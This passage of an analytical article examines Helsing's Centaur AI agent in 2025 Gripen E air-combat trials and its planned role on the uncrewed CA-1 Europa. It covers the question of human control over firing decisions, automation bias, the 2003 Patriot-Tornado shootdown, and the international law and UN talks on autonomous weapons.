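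More flights would help even more, and in June 2025 Saab promised a further series for the rest of that year. Felstead reported that it might include two-against-one or two-against-two fights. Breaking Defense wrote that a two-against-two fight would be simulated and depended on talks with the Swedish procurement agency. Helsing told the German news agency in September 2026 that Centaur was also being tested in real combat aircraft, but neither Helsing nor Saab appears to have published results from any Centaur flight after 3 June 2025.

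### Was it a "world first"?

The AI that flew the American X-62A had already fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023, so Centaur was not the first AI system to fly a jet against a human pilot. That fight also had people on board who could take over. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) notes that the US military called the test a success but did not say who had won.

Saab's claims are narrower. According to FlightGlobal's *Saab hails AI agent trial as BVR game-changer for Gripen E*, the company claimed the first use of an installed AI agent in beyond-visual-range (BVR) engagements during flight trials. In slides, Nilsson claimed the first AI "in a fully certified series aircraft" operating in controlled airspace, where air traffic controllers direct traffic. Reuters called the trial the first publicly known case of AI being tested in a warplane beyond visual range, or controlling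 a fully fledged jet instead of a test plane.

The X-62A does not contradict any of these claims, because it is a heavily modified F-16 and its 2023 fight was at close range. The other F-16s that the US Air Force has been converting for autonomous flight under its VENOM project do not contradict them either, since TWZ describes changes to their software, hardware and instruments. The qualification "publicly known" still matters, because air forces keep much of this work secret.

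Sources differ on whether the Gripen was a test aircraft. Segertoft insisted that it was "not a test aircraft", but Jennings calls it a testbed and AIN a trials aircraft. Both descriptions can be true if Saab used a production-standard jet for trials. Saab's point is that the agent didn't need a specially built aircraft.

Saab's own AI trials are a more serious challenge to the claim that Centaur was first. Johnsen (2026), in *Saab*, reports that the company confirmed in November 2026 that its AI had steered a Gripen E in BVR scenarios. If AIN is right that the test flights spanned around two years, the earliest took place in late 2024, about six months before Centaur's, but Felstead's date of 2025 leaves the order open. AIN also lists other tasks in these trials, such as assessing battle damage, so the earliest flights may not have involved air combat. Unless Saab gives the dates, Centaur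 is the first AI agent publicly known to have flown a production-standard fighter in BVR engagements, though perhaps not the first to do so.

### Centaur and the CA-1 Europa

Helsing's plans for Centaur go beyond the Gripen. It announced the purchase of Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian maker of light training aircraft, in early June 2025 and completed it in July, according to FlightGlobal. On 25 September, Helsing (2025) unveiled a full-size design study of the CA-1 Europa at Grob's site, which had taken 14 weeks to produce. The planned jet would be 11 metres long, have a maximum take-off weight of four tonnes and fly at just under the speed of sound.

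Helsing said the aircraft was "natively controllable" by Centaur, but the only flight demonstration it mentioned was on the Gripen. There is no public record of Centaur flying any Grob aircraft. The CA-1 had not flown by September 2026, when Helsing still expected a first test flight in 2027. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) reports that the company wants to deliver the first aircraft to the German armed forces before 2030.

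Progress on the CA-1 aircraft is easy to confuse with progress on the Centaur agent. In July 2026 the sensor maker Hensoldt announced an order for three missile warning systems for the CA-1. The order is a step towards a working jet, but it isn't evidence of how well Centaur fights. The first flight will also mainly test whether the aircraft works.

The Gripen trials are only a partial guide to how Centaur will perform on the CA-1. The new jet will have different sensors and handle differently, so the agent will need new training and tests. Its main job may also be different. The Baltic flights tested a duel between fighters, but Helsing's announcement mentions precision strikes deep in enemy territory, and the July report describes the aircraft as intended for air-to-ground missions. The CA-1 will also have no pilot on board to take over when something goes wrong or to receive a firing cue.

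## Who decides to fire: the debate over AI in air combat

An air combat engagement involves at least four decisions, and an air force can give each one to a person or to software:

- how to manoeuvre
- which aircraft to treat as a target
- when to recommend a shot
- whether to launch

In the 2025 Gripen trials, Centaur chose the manoeuvres and recommended the shots, and the pilot decided whether to launch the simulated missile. Nilsson's scenario had only one opponent, so the planners had in effect chosen Centaur's target before take-off, and the trials hardly tested target choice. Army Recognition lists target prioritisation among the aims of Centaur's training, but ranking several known enemies is easier than working out whether an unknown aircraft is an enemy.

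The companies' wording makes this division harder to see. Helsing's announcement said that Centaur "ultimately engages adversaries" and that it "gave fire commands to the pilot". Both can be true if "engages" covers everything up to the launch, but someone who read only the first phrase would think the software had fired. Saab wrote that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", and executives quoted in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025) said it recommended missile shots. The choice of word matters because a command leaves the pilot less room to judge than a recommendation does. Neither company has published what the cue looked like or what information came with it.

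### The case for air combat agents

Supporters argue that air combat needs decisions faster than people can make them. In slides, Nilsson predicts warfare in which decisions take seconds or minutes, with people in the loop "on a higher abstraction level". At Helsing's press day in July 2025, Resilience Media watched a simulated AI jet dodge a missile at the last second, and Helsing's Stephanie Lingemann said only an AI system could calculate such a late turn.

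That is a good reason to let software manoeuvre the aircraft, but a weaker reason to let it launch missiles. Two fighters 100 km apart take about three minutes to meet, which is usually long enough for a person to approve a shot. Supporters of autonomous firing can answer that real battles involve more aircraft. If six opponents approach at once, a person has about 30 seconds to decide on each.

They also argue that an agent frees the pilot's attention. Saab's Johan Segertoft said that "the pilot is still the commander of the aircraft, and will continue to be", according to TWZ. With an agent handling the long-range fight, he said, the pilot has more "brain power" for other things.

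The objection is that people who hand over a task often lose track of it. In a 1995 experiment with a simulated navigation task, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had relied on full automation understood their situation less well and were slower to decide once the automation failed. But pilots already use autopilots, and they might use the time they save to check who the target is, where their judgement is most useful. Saab could settle this by measuring what pilots notice while Centaur flies, but it has published no such measurements.

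Segertoft's statement was accurate for the trials, but it is a weak promise about the future because a commander can delegate nearly every decision and still be the commander. Army Recognition reports Saab's more specific position that humans keep authority over "critical combat decisions", but doesn't say which decisions count as critical.

Another argument is that adversaries will field such agents anyway. ZME Science quotes Helsing's Antoine Bordes as saying that if Europe doesn't do this with its own values, others will do it elsewhere. Stew Campbell, a retired Royal Air Force officer who has tested Centaur in a simulator, told Forces News' *Digital dogfight* that the sooner his side embraced the technology, the sooner it would get ahead of other nations.

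Every country can make this argument, and each one's preparations then give the others a reason to speed up. Supporters reply that a country gains nothing by holding back if its opponents don't. Even if they are right, this only shows that Europe needs good agents. To prove that the agent must also make the launch decision, they would have to show that waiting for a person loses fights. Helsing has not published a test of this, though it could easily run Centaur in a simulator with and without a five-second delay for human approval and compare the results.

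Finally, small air forces need more aircraft. In its brochure for the CA-1 Europa, Helsing argues that fleets have shrunk because modern fighters are so complex, and calls pilots both an operational constraint and an unacceptable risk. Lingemann said it takes three to seven years to train a fighter pilot. According to The Times' *The AI Fighter Pilot Wins* (2025), Helsing's Torsten Reil said the uncrewed jet would sell for "a fraction" of the $70 million to $100 million that a fighter costs, but wouldn't be more precise.

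However, it is hard for a person to make careful decisions about many aircraft at once. An operator who oversees one aircraft can follow its whole engagement, but one who oversees ten may receive several requests to fire in the same minute. Airbus' *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which a person gives such an aircraft a task, such as scanning a sector, and the aircraft works out how to fly it. The operator then doesn't have to steer, but judging whether a particular shot is right takes as long as before.

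### Does a pilot who approves a shot really decide?

The pilot is a useful safeguard only if he or she actually judges the cues. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

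Professional pilots make the same mistakes. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments didn't show a fire.

A more reliable agent may make the problem worse. If one cue in 500 is wrong, a pilot could train for years without noticing a bad one and would conclude that checking is a waste of time. *Autonomy and trust*, an essay by someone who writes as a designer at Helsing, warns that operators who trust an AI system too much stop examining its output and miss its errors.

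To keep pilots from relying too much on the agent, instructors can include wrong cues in training, and the display can show why the agent recommends firing. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Fighter pilots have good reason to feel accountable because they may have to answer for a death, but they have much less time to check than airline pilots do.

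Critics of autonomous weapons therefore want the person to do more than press a button, and many call for "meaningful human control", a term that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It means roughly that a person must understand each use of force and be able to decide on it, but governments and campaigners disagree about how much understanding and time this requires. A Gripen pilot who can see the target's track, knows how it was identified and has 20 seconds to refuse would probably meet the standard, but one who sees only a light that means "shoot" would not.

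Some scholars doubt that the standard can work at all. Hälterlein and Weber, in *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, reject the idea that people can preserve their autonomy in dealing with such weapons simply by keeping control of them. Centaur illustrates the difficulty. The pilot still decides whether to launch, but by the time Centaur gives a firing cue, it has already chosen the distance, the angle and the moment, so a pilot who refuses may be giving up the best shot of the fight.

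### The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded radio query used to identify friendly aircraft but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

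The software chose the target and people decided to launch. Having people decide didn't help, because the crew had almost no information beyond what the computer gave them. Their battery lacked its own communications equipment, so they couldn't get a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

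The case is strong evidence that a person's approval can be almost worthless, but weaker evidence against automation itself. The board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado even if the crew had acted the same way.

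A Gripen pilot would often be better placed than the Patriot crew, because the pilot can turn away to gain time and a radar aircraft may supply a second view of the target. But without that outside data, as in some of the Baltic runs, the pilot would depend on the same onboard sensors as the agent.

### Identification, responsibility and testing

People often answer worries about mistaken targets by arguing that air combat puts fewer civilians at risk than attacks on the ground. A fighter over the Baltic Sea, for example, has no civilians on the ground near its targets. Simon Brünjes, who leads Helsing's work on strike drones, gave the presence of civilians as a reason to keep people in charge of those drones. He told journalists that he had seen targets close to kindergartens near the front in Ukraine.

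Fighters share the sky with airliners, and a single mistake can kill hundreds of people. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298, and Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176. People decided to fire in all three cases, so human control doesn't guarantee that airliners are safe. An AI agent, which wouldn't panic, might do better by checking transponders, flight paths and airline schedules, but there is no public evidence that Centaur can tell an airliner from a bomber.

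If an agent contributes to a wrongful death, it may be unclear who is responsible. Supporters can reply that the machine doesn't need to be accountable, because the law already holds commanders and states responsible for the weapons they use. This argument works well when a commander could have foreseen the result, but less well when a neural network does something that neither its developers nor its users expected. The pilot who approved the shot may then take the blame for a judgement that was mostly the agent's. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

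Nilsson's slides also raise the question of whether tactics should come from the air force or from industry, but don't answer it. Pilots traditionally learn tactics that their own service has developed and approved, whereas Centaur's tactics come from training in which Helsing runs the process and chooses the rewards.

Learned tactics are also hard to certify. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but they can't easily tell from the numbers inside a neural network why it acts as it does, so they have to rely largely on testing. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, they need about 3,000 consecutive engagements without a serious mistake. That is easy in a simulator but impractical in the air. Strictly speaking, they also have to restart the count with each of Helsing's weekly versions.

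One solution is to put ordinary, fully tested software around the agent. For example, it could block every cue outside the combat area or against an aircraft that a person had not declared hostile. Marcus Wandt's report that Centaur behaved predictably in the Gripen is encouraging, but he was describing how it flew, and only in a few engagements. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a NATO centre for air power, warns that incomplete or malicious training data can lead an AI system to make dangerous decisions.

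Some critics would object even to an agent that never made a mistake. In a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the political scientist Frank Sauer describes the argument that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions violates human dignity, except in self-defence. The argument applies to enemy soldiers too, although the law of war permits killing them. Sauer grants that it may make no difference to the dead whether a person or an algorithm decided. In air combat, the objection is weakest when the opponent is an uncrewed aircraft.

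### What changes on the CA-1 Europa

With nobody on board the CA-1 Europa, any human approval has to come from the ground or from another aircraft, over a data link that an enemy can jam. Helsing's leaders have spoken about human authority several times:

- In June 2024, when Helsing agreed to work with Airbus (2024) on a different uncrewed jet, Gundbert Scherf said there would always be "a human in the loop" but that the most dangerous parts of a mission would need a high degree of autonomy.
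- When Helsing unveiled the CA-1 in September 2025, Reil said that people would always be in the loop for decisions on which targets it struck, The Times reported.
- Scherf told the magazine Der Spiegel that Helsing does not build "autonomous killer machines" and that no machine in its system makes any decision, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*.

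Scherf's remark to Der Spiegel can't be literally true of Centaur, which decides how to manoeuvre. He was answering a question about AI weapons in general and went on to talk about reconnaissance, so he probably meant decisions to attack.

Reil's promise is more useful because it concerns the CA-1 itself, but it covers the choice of target and may not cover the launch. "In the loop" usually means a system waits for a person's approval, while "on the loop" means it goes ahead unless a person stops it. If an operator chose a target before take-off and the aircraft decided an hour later when to fire, Reil's words would still be accurate. Whether that counts as meaningful human control would depend on how much had changed in that hour.

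The hardest question is what the aircraft should do when it loses contact. On its product page, *CA-1 Europa*, Helsing promises "fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments", which would include places where the enemy jams communications. An aircraft could fly and navigate there by itself but still need permission to fire, so the phrase doesn't contradict Reil. Helsing has not explained how the two fit together, but there are three main possibilities.

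The aircraft could break off its attack. Helsing's strike drones already do this, according to Brünjes: if one loses contact, it returns to the last point where it had a connection, and a person decides again. This is the safest rule, but it would let an enemy stop a whole fleet of CA-1s by jamming their links.

It could instead attack only targets that a person had approved before take-off. This suits bridges and other fixed targets, and cruise missiles have worked this way for decades. It's much less suitable for air combat, because nobody can approve in advance a fighter that appears halfway through the mission.

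Another option is to let the aircraft choose its own targets within a set area and time. This would be the most useful option against enemy fighters, but it would break Reil's promise. Self-defence is a weaker justification for the CA-1 than for the Gripen, because nobody on board would die if the CA-1 turned away or was lost.

Brünjes has said that Helsing's policy might depend on the war. He told journalists that removing the human from its drones was technically possible and that the company had decided against it on moral grounds. But a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", he said, because a country could lose if it couldn't match an enemy that had no such scruples. He was speaking about drones, not the CA-1, but a full-scale war with Russia is the kind of war Helsing is building the jet for. His remark therefore makes the word "always" less reassuring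 when Helsing's leaders use it.

### The law and the UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Germany and Sweden are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

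In a 2022 working paper, Germany, Sweden and five other European countries jointly proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. Under this proposal, Helsing could clearly build a CA-1 that waited for approval, subject to regulation. It might also be able to build one that picked its own targets inside an area set by a commander, since the commander would still have some control.

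The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The Gripen in the 2025 trials doesn't meet this definition because the pilot made the launch decision. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others only if a person could step in and if there were limits on their targets, where and for how long they are used, and the situations in which they operate.

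A CA-1 that autonomously fired at enemy fighters over empty sea might stay within many of these limits, because a fighter is plainly a military object. Predictability would be the hardest requirement to meet, because Centaur learns its own tactics.

UN talks on the subject have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal negotiations.

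About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Some observers and former officers told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. That would avoid a Russian veto, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

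Helsing said it expected the CA-1 to be operational by 2029. Even if countries reached an agreement in 2028, they would then need time to ratify a treaty, so the first rules on when a CA-1 may fire are likely to come from the air forces that buy it.
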